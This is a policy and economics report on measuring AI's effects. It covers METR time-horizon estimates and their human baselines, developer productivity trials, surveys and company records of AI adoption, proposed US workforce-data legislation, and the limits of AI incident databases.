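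The people METR hires are also new to each project, while a professional doing similar work would already know the code. METR therefore thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need, and suggests reading a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer. The field matters even more. According to the METR note, horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

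In the formula, success depends only on the ratio t/h. If every human time were twice as long, every horizon would double, but the time between doublings would stay the same. Errors in the human times should therefore affect individual horizons much more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found this when reanalysing METR's data. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent when the analysis accounted for failed human attempts. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with a measured horizon of five hours could then have a true horizon of about two hours, or of more than eleven.

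An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, found a similar pattern with a different measure, the task length at which an AI system's success rate equals people's. If better-motivated people could do METR's longest tasks about twice as well, the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on this measure would be only 36 minutes, but the estimated date at which AI reaches human level would move only from early to late 2026.

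Errors that vary with task length can still distort the trend. Suppose METR's times are right for one-hour tasks but twice too long for eight-hour tasks. Models that seem to have gone from one hour to eight in a year (three doublings) would really have gone from one to four (two doublings), so the doubling time would be six months, not four. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger people on harder tasks, which would distort the trend in a similar way, and asked METR for the data. The long-run trend is less sensitive to such errors than the recent one because METR's tasks span a range of about 10,000 to one, or some 13 doublings, and a twofold error at the top changes the count by only one.

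The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for AI. Difficulty therefore rose much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

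All of these problems get worse as models approach the top of the test. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent but affected older models less (METR, 2026). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

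METR updated its time horizon measure on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has an appendix on the estimation of difficulty and human baselines. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added some tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and some that are more open-ended. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

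Open-ended tasks need a different kind of baseline because their results are harder to grade. A computer can check whether a program runs, but a qualified person has to read a research proposal to judge its quality, and other qualified people may disagree. Researchers would therefore have to pay experts both to do the task and to mark the results.

### What longer baselines would cost

Measuring human times for 30 tasks of 40 hours each, with three successful attempts at every task, would take 180 attempts and 7,200 hours if half of all attempts failed and failed attempts lasted as long as successful ones. That is nearly three times as many hours as the original study used. At $150 an hour, the rate METR paid developers in a 2025 trial of AI tools, the attempts would cost about $1.1 million, excluding the cost of writing the tasks and checking the results.

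The failure rate strongly affects the cost. If three-quarters of attempts failed, the same baselines would take 14,400 hours and cost about $2.2 million. Requiring only one success per task would cut the original cost to $360,000, but one unusually fast or slow engineer could then distort the time estimate for a task.

The January 2026 suite would have been cheaper to complete. Measuring its 26 unmeasured long tasks the same way would have taken at least 1,248 hours and cost at least $187,000, or more if many of the tasks run well beyond eight hours. A METR author called both writing tasks and collecting baselines "super expensive" and said the team had done as little of each as it could while still getting a robust result.

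The cost rises because each new generation of models has to be tested on longer tasks. METR's estimates of the doubling time for task length differ by period. The table shows what each estimate would imply if it held for another year, starting from the 7,200-hour study above.

| Period used for the doubling time | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Length of each task after a year | Human hours for 30 tasks | Cost at $150 an hour |
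|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 145 hours | 26,000 | $3.9 million |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 276 hours | 50,000 | $7.5 million |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 690 hours | 124,000 | $19 million |

A doubling time of 3.6 months, which lies between the two faster estimates, would raise the cost tenfold in a year. Old baselines remain usable, so these sums cover only tasks at the limit of what models can do. Recruitment might fail before the money ran out. A 690-hour task takes 17 weeks of full-time work, and few good engineers would want to spend four months competing with two others on the same project when nobody will use the result.

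Whether a better human baseline is worth the money depends on the decision. A forecaster who needs only the long-run trend could reasonably do without one, since the trend holds up well under different assumptions about human times. A regulator whose rule applied to models with a time horizon above 40 hours would need one, because an error of the size ErnestScribbler considered would mean that a model measured at 40 hours might really be at 17 or 92. But as with other shared tests, whoever paid for the better baseline would receive little of the benefit.

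### Trials of work with and without AI

Time horizons measure what AI does alone. To find out whether AI helps people at work, researchers need to compare the same kind of work with and without it. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't would mislead if the users were already faster or used it mainly on easy tasks. A randomised trial avoids this by deciding at random who may use AI, or on which tasks.

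METR ran a controlled trial from February to June 2025 with experienced open-source developers, whom it paid $150 an hour. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each one. The developers recorded how long each task took. Unlike the people who do METR's time-horizon tasks, they were working on code they knew. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI tools were allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent).

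That figure applies to early 2025 tools used by people who already knew their projects well. To update it, METR began a second trial in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe what went wrong in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The second trial had 57 developers, ten from the first trial and 47 new, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR cut the pay to $50 an hour.

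This time, returning developers took 18 percent less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and new recruits took 4 percent less (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Neither result rules out zero effect. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI were missing from the study.

More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent told METR that they held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, even though, at $50 an hour, such a task would have paid $1,000 without AI and only $100 with it.

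If developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, a trial will understate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI saves 10 percent of the time on 60 of them and 50 percent on the other 40, so it saves 26 percent overall. If the developer withholds half of the 40, the trial will find a saving of 20 percent. If the developer withholds all 40, it will find 10 percent. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

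Smaller problems point to the same difficulty. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when the trial forbade AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some ran AI agents in the background while working on something else, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Others chose different kinds of task or produced work of different quality when they could use AI, and comparing only hours would miss these changes.

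The lower pay makes the result harder to interpret. METR believes developers withheld tasks mainly because they had come to expect more from AI, but accepts that the pay cut probably contributed. Because both changed at once, the trial can't show how many developers would have come back at $150 an hour. METR is considering higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop developers from holding back tasks, but it would deter even more of them from joining and make real effects harder to detect.

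### When few people still work without AI

Delaying a survey or an incident count usually means losing the figures for the months in between, but delaying a baseline of work without AI could mean never getting one. METR's trial shows an early stage of this problem, in which people can still work without AI but no longer want to. One participant compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

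Higher pay would bring some people back, but someone who has used AI every day for three years may be out of practice without it, and someone who started work last year may never have learned to do the job unaided. Both would be slower without AI than a comparable worker in 2024, so a later trial could exaggerate how much AI had helped. In METR's second trial, the missing tasks probably made the estimated speed-up too small. A later trial could therefore have errors in both directions, and it would be hard to tell which was larger.

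Adopting AI agents also changes how work is organised. Once a company has reorganised its projects around agents, forbidding them for a week shows only how badly the new arrangement works without them. Estimating AI's effect on productivity requires a comparison with how the company would have performed had it never adopted them.

This favours collecting baselines early in occupations where AI use is growing but many people still work without it. It may already be late to start in software development. The case is weaker where no decision would depend on the comparison. Few people today need to know how fast accountants worked before spreadsheets, and eventually few may need to know how fast programmers worked before AI.

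For many purposes, researchers can compare a new model with an older one instead. METR tried this in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026. It randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

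This design solves two of the earlier problems: participants don't have to work without AI, and they can't withhold tasks because METR chooses them. But it is less realistic, since participants are no longer working on their own projects, and a pilot with one task can't show whether the speed-up would be similar on others. Researchers could link a series of such comparisons to follow progress from model to model, much as statisticians link price indexes when the goods in the shops change. But a series that starts with Opus 4.6 leaves out everything that AI had already changed by then. Measuring those earlier changes requires a comparison with people working without AI, and for experienced open-source developers, METR's 2025 trial may be the best such comparison that anyone will have.

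### Testing people and AI together

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that tests which pit AI against people encourage developers to build replacements for workers. They would instead measure how much better people do with AI than without it. Besides speed and accuracy, they would measure whether people learn from the system and know when to trust it, and how well the person and system together recover from mistakes.

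A system's score when tested alone can be a poor guide to how useful it is. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by Bansal and co-authors showing that a more accurate AI system can make a team of person and AI perform worse, because people find it harder to predict the system's errors. A hospital where radiologists will check every AI reading therefore needs to know how the radiologists perform with the system, not just that the system beats them by itself. Tests of whether AI could help someone build a biological weapon already work partly in this way, since the danger comes from what a person could do with the system's help.

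Kulveit and colleagues' claim about incentives is less secure. Developers aim at the tests that everyone reports, but they also build what customers will pay for, and many customers want to save on wages. New tests would not remove that demand. The researchers would still keep solo tests, which a driverless car, for example, clearly needs. They propose cheap solo tests for initial screening, simulated users for product development, and trials with real people for systems close to release. They accept that simulated users can't replace these trials because they probably show too little of real people's biases, tiredness and variety.

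They also accept that working with people is slower and more expensive, though they give no price. A rough one follows from the standard formula for the number of people needed in each of two groups,

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

where σ is the spread of individual results and δ is the difference that the trial should detect. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Both quantities are in logarithms here, because working times vary by multiples. Suppose people's times typically vary by a factor of 2.3, as in the reanalysis of METR's data, and each person works for about eight hours at $150 an hour. Detecting a 20 percent saving in time would take about 223 people in each group and cost about $535,000. Detecting a 50 percent saving would take only 23 in each group and cost about $55,000.

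Those sums cover one task and one comparison. Researchers could reduce them by having each person do several tasks, some with AI and some without, which removes much of the variation between people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest shared testing platforms and point out that clinical trials already have a market of firms that recruit participants quickly.

The larger cost comes from repeating the trials. Once researchers have timed people working alone, they can compare every later model with those times. But how people work with one model is weak evidence of how they would work with the next, so each important release needs a new trial. At $535,000 per trial, testing ten releases would cost more than $5 million for a single task. Each trial also needs a comparison group, either people without AI, who are getting harder to recruit, or people using an older model that its developer still offers.

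## Surveys and company records of AI use

A trial can show how much time AI saves its participants. Estimating the total time saved across an economy also requires knowing how many businesses and workers use AI. But estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2025 range from 9 to 78 percent, according to Goldschlag's comparison of the main surveys and company datasets.

| Source | Coverage | What counts as using AI | Share of businesses |
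|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey, old question | US employers | Use in producing goods and services | 10% in September 2025 (9% on average over the year) |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey, new question | US employers | Use in any business function | 17% in November 2025 |
| Eurostat | EU firms with at least ten employees | Use of at least one listed AI technology | 20% in 2025 |
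| Ramp AI Index | Customers of Ramp, a US expense-management company | Paying for AI models or tools | 26% in January 2025, 48% in February 2026 |
| Yotzov and co-authors, narrow measure | Senior executives of US firms | Generating text with language models | 54% |
| Yotzov and co-authors, broad measure | Senior executives of US firms | Any AI-related technology | 78% |

### Why the estimates differ

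Differences in how surveys define AI explain about a third of the gap between the highest and lowest estimates. Yotzov and co-authors asked executives about technologies ranging from language models to robots and driverless vehicles. Only 54 percent of the American firms used language models to generate text, so the broader definition accounts for 24 of the gap's 69 percentage points.

The executives' 54 percent is still about three times the Census Bureau's 17 percent, even though the bureau's new question covers more kinds of AI. Goldschlag doubts that much of the gap arises because executives know more about their firms than whoever fills in the government form. When Census Bureau researchers compared answers from owners and top executives with those from administrative staff, the differences were too small to explain the gap. In small firms the boss often fills in the form, yet these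 firms reported a rate of only about 18 percent in early 2026.

The size of the firms in the sample probably matters more. In 2021, 4.8 percent of US businesses used AI, compared with 44.2 percent of those with at least 25,000 employees, according to *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AEA Committee on Economic Statistics' summary of a meeting of 40 economists and other experts. A survey that leans towards large firms will therefore find much more AI use than one that gives every firm equal weight.

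Ramp's figures are further evidence that the sample matters. Ramp counts only businesses that pay for AI, a stricter test than the Census Bureau's, yet its adoption rate for February 2026 was 48 percent, compared with the bureau's 18 percent. Most of the difference presumably comes from the kind of business that becomes a Ramp customer.

Some respondents also use AI without knowing it, because a supplier has built it into their software. Others change what they count as AI. A firm that called its fraud-detection program "AI" in 2019 might now use the term only for chatbots.

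The best figure depends on the decision. A regulator working out how many businesses a rule would affect needs the share of firms that use AI. A labour department planning retraining needs the share of workers employed by those firms, which can be much larger. Suppose 99 firms have 10 employees each, one firm has 990, and only the large one uses AI. Then 1 percent of firms use AI, but that firm employs half of all workers. Fewer than 6 percent of American firms used AI in 2018, but the rate was 18 percent when researchers weighted firms by employment, according to Brookings' *Counting AI*.

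### Official surveys of businesses

The Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey has the largest sample, between 300,000 and 850,000 firms depending on the year. The bureau draws the sample from its register of all non-farm employers and uses a long questionnaire, so researchers can compare a firm's use of AI with its other characteristics. They have found that firms using AI tend to be larger and younger, produce more per worker and pay higher wages. Manufacturers' productivity fell at first after they adopted AI, then grew.

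The survey is much weaker on trends, partly because its AI questions keep changing. The 2018 and 2021 forms covered five specific technologies, such as machine vision, over the previous year. The 2019 and 2023 forms covered AI in general over the previous three years. The 2020 form covered AI in innovation, and the 2022 form covered AI research and the extent of AI use. Reported use was 3 to 6 percent in the 2018 and 2019 surveys and about 6 percent in the 2023 survey, but the questions differed too much to conclude that use had not changed. Results also take two years to appear, so the survey is better for explaining which firms adopted AI than for measuring how many use it now.

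The 2025 round of a newer Census Bureau survey, the Annual Integrated Economic Survey, was due to ask firms how much they spend on AI. Those answers will also take time to appear, since the latest results available in mid-2026 were for 2023.

The Business Trends and Outlook Survey gives up detail for speed. The bureau divides a sample of about 1.2 million employers into panels of about 200,000 and publishes new results every two weeks, within about a month of collecting them. Between 10 and 15 percent of firms respond, so each panel yields 20,000 to 30,000 responses.

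A survey with 25,000 answers is large enough for a national figure. If the answers came from a simple random sample, an estimate of 18 percent would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point. Spread evenly across 50 states, they would give 500 answers per state and a margin of about 3.4 points. The bureau also withholds any figure that might reveal an individual firm's answers, which is why about 28 percent of the state figures on AI use for 2023 to 2025 are missing.

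The margin of error doesn't account for firms that don't respond. If firms that use AI were half as likely to respond as other firms, a measured rate of 18 percent would mean a true rate of about 30 percent. If they were twice as likely to respond, the true rate would be about 10 percent. The bureau can adjust for the size and industry of the firms that respond, but it doesn't know how many of the other firms use AI.

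The wording of the survey question has affected measured AI use more than any change in the economy has. Under the old question, which asked about using AI to produce goods and services, measured use rose from about 4 percent in late 2023 to about 10 percent in September 2025. A builder that used AI only to write advertisements could truthfully answer no. Under the broader question asked in November 2025, the figure was 17 percent. At the earlier pace, use would have grown only about half a point in those two months, so the new wording probably explains nearly all of the jump. By February 2026 the figure had risen by one more point.

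Asking the same firms both questions for several months would link the old and new figures into one series more reliably than multiplying the old figures by 1.7. Multiplying assumes that the ratio between the two kinds of use was the same in 2023 as in 2025, which seems unlikely, since general-purpose chatbots made office uses much easier.

The bureau has twice added a longer set of AI questions, first in the winter of 2023 to 2024 and again two years later. An analysis by Bonney and co-authors found that 44 percent of firms using AI used it to assist employees with their tasks. About 10 percent used it for tasks employees had done before, and 11 percent for new ones. Of the firms that had handed tasks to AI, 71 percent said the number of tasks was "a small number". The form doesn't define that phrase, so a firm with three employees and a firm with 3,000 may mean very different things by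 it.

The European Union's equivalent survey has a steadier design. National statistical offices run it every year with a common questionnaire, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes the results. The questionnaire lists specific technologies, such as text mining and image recognition, and a firm counts as using AI if it uses at least one. In 2025, 20 percent of firms with ten or more employees did, up from 13.5 percent in 2024. That is about two or three points above the American rate, but the US survey includes employers with fewer than ten workers and uses a general question about AI, so the gap is weak evidence that European firms use AI more. The European figures are more useful for comparing EU countries with each other.

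### Surveys of workers and executives

The main US household survey has no AI questions, so academics and pollsters have surveyed workers about their use of AI. The best-known academic survey is the Real-Time Population Survey, which Bick, Blandin and Deming developed with the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas to resemble the official one. It collected 2,500 to 5,000 responses in each of three rounds in 2024. By the end of that year, about 27 percent of workers had used generative AI at work in the previous week, and it saved them time equal to 1.4 percent of all workers' hours, including those of nonusers. That is about 5 percent of users' own hours, or two hours in a 40-hour week.

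A similar survey by Hartley and co-authors, with about 4,300 people in its first round, found that 30 percent of workers used AI in December 2024 and 36 percent a year later. Pollsters report lower figures. Pew Research put use at work at 16 percent in 2024 and 21 percent in 2025, and Gallup put it at 12 and then 19 percent. Pew asks people how much of their work is done with AI, and someone who gets help with a few emails a week could reasonably answer "not much" or "none".

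Survey estimates of AI use depend heavily on how often someone has to use AI to count as a user. According to Brookings, nearly 26 percent of respondents in Gallup's panel for the last quarter of 2025 used AI daily or several times a week, and another 19 percent used it at least sometimes during the year, so the share of users could be reported as either 26 or 45 percent.

Academic surveys are quick and flexible, and the better ones can show official agencies which questions work. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Monroe (2026) describes a nationally representative survey of workers that Equitable Growth, an economics research group, helped fund. But academic samples are small, and the questions are tested less than official ones. The Census Bureau tests new questions on the kind of people who will have to answer them, and drops or rewrites any that they cannot answer.

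The executive survey by Yotzov and co-authors covered about 6,000 executives at firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Three central banks helped run it. Around 90 percent of firms said AI had not affected their employment or productivity in the past three years, but only about 40 percent expected no effect in the next three. Executives are well placed to report whether their firm has bought a technology, but their forecasts deserve less trust because they may be repeating what everyone else expects.

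The surveys agree more about how heavily firms use AI than about how many use it at all. Federal Reserve economists concluded in mid-2026 that adoption was growing rapidly but most firms used AI only lightly or not at all (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*).

### What company records show

AI providers and business-service companies can observe behaviour directly, without relying on anyone's memory or definition of AI. However, each sees only its own customers and can stop publishing at any time. The last column lists possible reasons for stopping, though the companies have not announced plans to do so.

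| Record | What its owner observes | What it misses | Why it might stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Economic Index | Tasks people bring to Claude | Users of other systems; the user's actual job | Figures on automation could bring bad publicity |
| OpenAI's study of ChatGPT | Subjects of messages in the consumer product | Company accounts; users of other systems | Detailed figures could help competitors |
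| Microsoft's Copilot study | Work activities people ask for help with, and how well it goes | Users of other systems | Changes to the product could make new figures hard to compare |
| Ramp AI Index | Businesses' payments for AI | Free tools, AI included in other software, businesses that use other expense systems | The index might stop attracting customers |
| ADP payroll data | Who works for each client and what they earn | Whether anyone uses AI; employers with other payroll systems | Clients might object to research on their staff |

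Anthropic's first index, in 2025, sorted Claude conversations by the kind of work task they resembled. Software development and writing made up about half of use. In 36 percent of occupations, at least a quarter of the typical tasks appeared in the conversations. This doesn't show how many people in those occupations use AI, because Anthropic sees the task but not the person's job. For example, a history student who asks Claude to fix a program may add to the apparent use of AI among programmers.

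OpenAI's study found that writing was the most common work task and that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53 percent to more than 70 percent of all use. Goldschlag's summary mistakenly gives those figures for work-related messages. The study covered only ChatGPT's consumer product, so it probably understates the share of people's total use that is for work.

Microsoft's researchers classified conversations with Bing Copilot by activity and by how successful they were, then scored occupations on how well AI could be applied to them. People most often asked for help with creating, processing and communicating information. Microsoft now calls the product Copilot, and any later study of it may cover different users and uses.

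Adding up providers' figures would not give a national total, because someone who uses both ChatGPT and Claude would be counted twice, and a company that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers would be left out. The omission looks small so far, since fewer than 6 percent of consumers who used AI used such models in a March 2026 poll that Carollo and colleagues cite. But Carollo and colleagues also report large recent gains for these models on low-cost platforms that serve heavy users, so providers' records could soon miss more AI use.

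Ramp and ADP have records of payments rather than conversations with AI. Ramp's data can link spending on AI to other spending. One study found that businesses that had relied on online freelance marketplaces cut their spending there as they spent more on AI. ADP processes payrolls for many employers, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used its data to compare young workers in different occupations. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to other occupations, after controlling for changes that affected whole firms.

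The ADP study is probably the most worrying evidence on jobs so far, but its payroll data contain nothing about AI use. The researchers inferred it from people's occupations, and other things have also changed in those occupations. Two studies of job postings and career profiles found that the decline in early-career hiring began before ChatGPT's release. A third found that policies on working from home predicted the decline more reliably than AI did. To tell whether AI was responsible, researchers would also need to know which of the employers had adopted it, and when.

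Companies that let outside researchers study their records may also be unusual. The AEA Committee on Economic Statistics points out that if firms rarely share data after cutting jobs because of AI, published research will understate the likelihood of job losses.

### Proposals for better figures

Goldschlag makes eleven recommendations, which build mostly on existing surveys and records. Three of them would add survey questions about AI. The Annual Business Survey would ask about AI every year, and the Business Trends and Outlook Survey would run its longer set of AI questions annually. The main household survey would ask people how they use AI at work and at home. The monthly survey of job openings would ask employers about AI.

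Four recommendations would link records that agencies now hold separately. The most useful may be to add occupation to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which the Census Bureau compiles from millions of state wage records. Analysts could then see which occupations were growing or shrinking in each industry and place, and compare the results with ratings such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026). The data would cover enough workers to study groups such as young programmers, for which the household survey is too small.

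The occupations could come from federal tax returns or from employers. Taxpayers write their occupations on their returns, and researchers have already turned many of those entries into standard codes. But people file once a year and describe their jobs in their own words. States could instead require employers to report occupations with their wage records, as Washington State has begun to do. That would be more precise, but it would give employers more work, and the states would have to agree on a format.

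Goldschlag would also link firms' survey answers about AI to the wage records of their employees. Researchers could then compare hiring and pay at firms that use AI with those at similar firms that don't, a comparison the ADP study lacked. The Census Bureau already holds both sets of records, so employers would not have to fill in another form. Liya Palagashvili asked for the same link, and for wage records to include occupations, at the July 2026 Senate hearing that Roll Call covered. Even with the link, a difference between the two groups of firms might have a cause other than AI, since firms that adopt AI were often larger and more productive beforehand.

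The other two links would add the national directory of new hires and more universities' records. Employers must report each new hire to a state directory within 20 days, so the national directory would give earlier warning than the workforce indicators, which appear about nine months late. The additional university records would show which graduates were finding work. Goldschlag also wants the government to publish a count of new AI businesses and fund more research on confidential records.

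The last two recommendations concern AI companies. The first is that the large providers adopt a common method for turning conversations into statistics on tasks. Without one, a request to draft a contract could count as writing at one company and as legal work at another. The second is that companies give statistical agencies information on their business customers, under the laws that keep statistical records confidential. The agency would match each customer to its entry in the business register, as the Census Bureau already does for companies named on patents, and learn its industry, size and hiring.

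Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson propose a faster measure in a Brookings article. AI providers already count the tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) that their systems process. Under the proposal, they would convert all use, including image generation, into a common unit called the normalised token equivalent and report totals by industry and region. NIST would set the standards for counting and reporting. Analysts would combine the totals with surveys and update the resulting index as new data arrived.

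Such an index would measure how much people use AI, which a yes-or-no survey cannot. It would also come closer than any survey to the measure of exposure needed to calculate incident rates. But tokens are a poor guide to how much AI matters to a business. Suppose a law office asks a chatbot 200 questions in a month, at 1,000 tokens each, while a software company's coding agent uses 2 million tokens reading and rereading files. The index would show the software company using ten times as much AI as the law office, even if AI had changed the law office more. If a new model then did the same work with half the tokens, the index would fall although nobody was using AI less.

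The two proposals also handle privacy differently. Makridis and Brynjolfsson want providers to anonymise their data and combine it into totals before sharing it. Companies may accept this more readily, but no agency could later match those totals to individual firms' hiring. Providers would have to work out each customer's industry, and Goldschlag thinks they probably lack the information to do so. Official industry codes apply to a single place of business, while a provider may know only which company holds the account. A supermarket chain's account might serve its shops, its warehouses and its head office. Matching customers within a statistical agency solves that problem, but it requires providers to trust the agency with their customer lists.

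### The dispute over the job openings survey

The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey collects monthly counts of hires, quits, layoffs and open positions from employers, so it seems like an obvious place to ask about AI. The senators who wrote to the statistical agencies in spring 2026 suggested asking how many hires, job postings and layoffs were "directly related" to a business's use of AI. They also wanted the survey to record occupations.

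Goldschlag supports the AI questions but opposes adding occupations to the job openings survey. Employers would have to break down every figure by type of job each month, and the sample would still be too small to provide much information about most occupations. Adding occupations to the quarterly wage records would provide far more detail. The senators' approach would be faster, since the job openings survey is monthly and the workforce indicators take about nine months to appear. That speed might be useful for a national warning of trouble in a few large occupations. For most uses Goldschlag has the better argument, particularly as the Bureau of Labor Statistics is already reducing the survey's state figures from monthly to annual.

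The AI questions are more doubtful than either side suggests. A payroll clerk can count 12 layoffs but may not know how many were due to AI, and the outplacement firm's tally of job cuts already shows how unreliable employers' stated reasons can be. Goldschlag accepts that such answers will become less useful as AI becomes part of ordinary business and its effects become harder to separate from those of other changes. The question would also miss jobs that employers decided not to advertise.

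The bureau could more simply ask only whether the business uses AI. It could then compare layoffs and openings at firms that do and firms that don't, without asking employers to explain their decisions. If firms using AI had fewer openings than similar firms in the same industry, that would be better evidence of slower hiring than an employer's guess.

### The Action Plan and the two bills

The White House's AI Action Plan called for the AI Workforce Research Hub and told the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to study AI's effect on the labour market. The plan could not provide new money, because only Congress can do that. In mid-2026 Goldschlag still described the hub as something the plan and two bills in Congress aimed to create.

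The more detailed of these bills, Banks and Hickenlooper's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* in the U.S. Senate, would require AI questions in five surveys: the Annual Business Survey, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the main household survey, a survey of what jobs require and a survey of how Americans spend their time. The list omits the job openings survey. The questions would cover the kinds of AI people use, how intensively they use it and what happens to their work. The bill would also start a trial series on how workers move between at least 15 occupations that AI may affect.

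Under a voluntary programme, AI developers and the businesses using their systems would share anonymised data with the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The government could use the data only for statistics, not to enforce regulations or bring antitrust cases. That protection should make companies more willing to take part, but a company with embarrassing figures could still stay out. Agencies also could not match the data to firms' hiring records, because the data would be anonymised.

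If AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, employers would have to say so in their layoff notices and estimate the percentage of the job losses it caused. A good-faith estimate would satisfy the law. The section on these notices does not require states to send them to the federal government, so that gap in the national figures would remain.

The bill sets out an unusually careful process for choosing which data to collect. Within six months of its passage, the Department of Labor would have to hold a workshop where experts with opposing views would try to rank proposals by the value of the information they would produce. The department would then name at least five datasets, measures or analyses that offer the most value at a reasonable cost.

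The funding amounts in AGORA's *S3339 AI Workforce PREPARE Act 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the bill, add up to $50.5 million for 2026 to 2030, or about $10 million a year.

| Provision | Authorised for 2026 to 2030 |
|---|---|
| Employment forecasts for selected occupations | $18 million |
| Voluntary data-sharing by companies | $7 million |
| Prizes and grants for tests of what work AI can automate | $7 million |
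| Hiring AI experts | $6 million |
| Forecasting competition | $6 million |
| Workshops, studies and help for states | $6.5 million |
| AI questions in five federal surveys | No new money |
| AI Workforce Research Hub | No new money |
| Trial series on moves between occupations | No new money |

The bill rules out extra funding for the last three items. The agencies would have to add the survey questions within a year and pay for them from existing budgets, perhaps by dropping something else. Forecasts would get the largest sum, although they would depend partly on data that the unfunded provisions are supposed to produce. The bill only authorises the $50.5 million, and Congress would have to vote separately to provide it. Banks introduced the bill in December 2025, and it had reached a subcommittee hearing by the end of July 2026.

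The other bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is much broader. Its workforce provisions closely resemble those of the Senate bill, with a research hub, new survey questions, voluntary reporting by companies and a trial series on moves between occupations. It would add an effort to agree on standard definitions for workforce data. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* gives no funding amount for these measures, but lists $100 million a year for the federal centre that tests AI models.

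Obernolte and Trahan released the 269-page text on 4 June 2026 as a draft for public comment, before any formal introduction (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). In July, a group including both of them introduced a separate bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The sponsors' summary of that bill covers audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk at the largest AI developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The article mentions no workforce data.

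## AI incident reports and why they do not give rates

The number of AI incidents that people report depends on how often AI systems cause harm for a given amount of use, how much people use them, and how likely someone is to notice a harm and report it. As a formula,

R = r × E × p

where R is the number of reports, r is the incident rate, E is the exposure and p is the chance that somebody detects and reports any one incident. Public databases record only R. As Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, a rise in reports could therefore mean that AI has become more dangerous, that people are using it more, or that journalists have become more interested.

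Suppose incident reports rise from 100 to 200 a year while AI use triples. If the chance that an incident is reported stays the same, the rate of incidents per use has fallen by a third. If that chance has doubled, the rate has fallen by two-thirds. If it has halved, perhaps because newspapers cover fewer incidents, the rate has risen by a third.

### How the databases gather cases

The two best-known public collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, both rely mainly on news articles. Sean McGregor, a machine-learning safety researcher, began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, hoping to give AI a shared record of failures like aviation's. Its editors look for "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). They group all articles about the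 same event under one incident number. The database held 6,173 reports by mid-May 2026, according to McGregor's *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), and its incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July.

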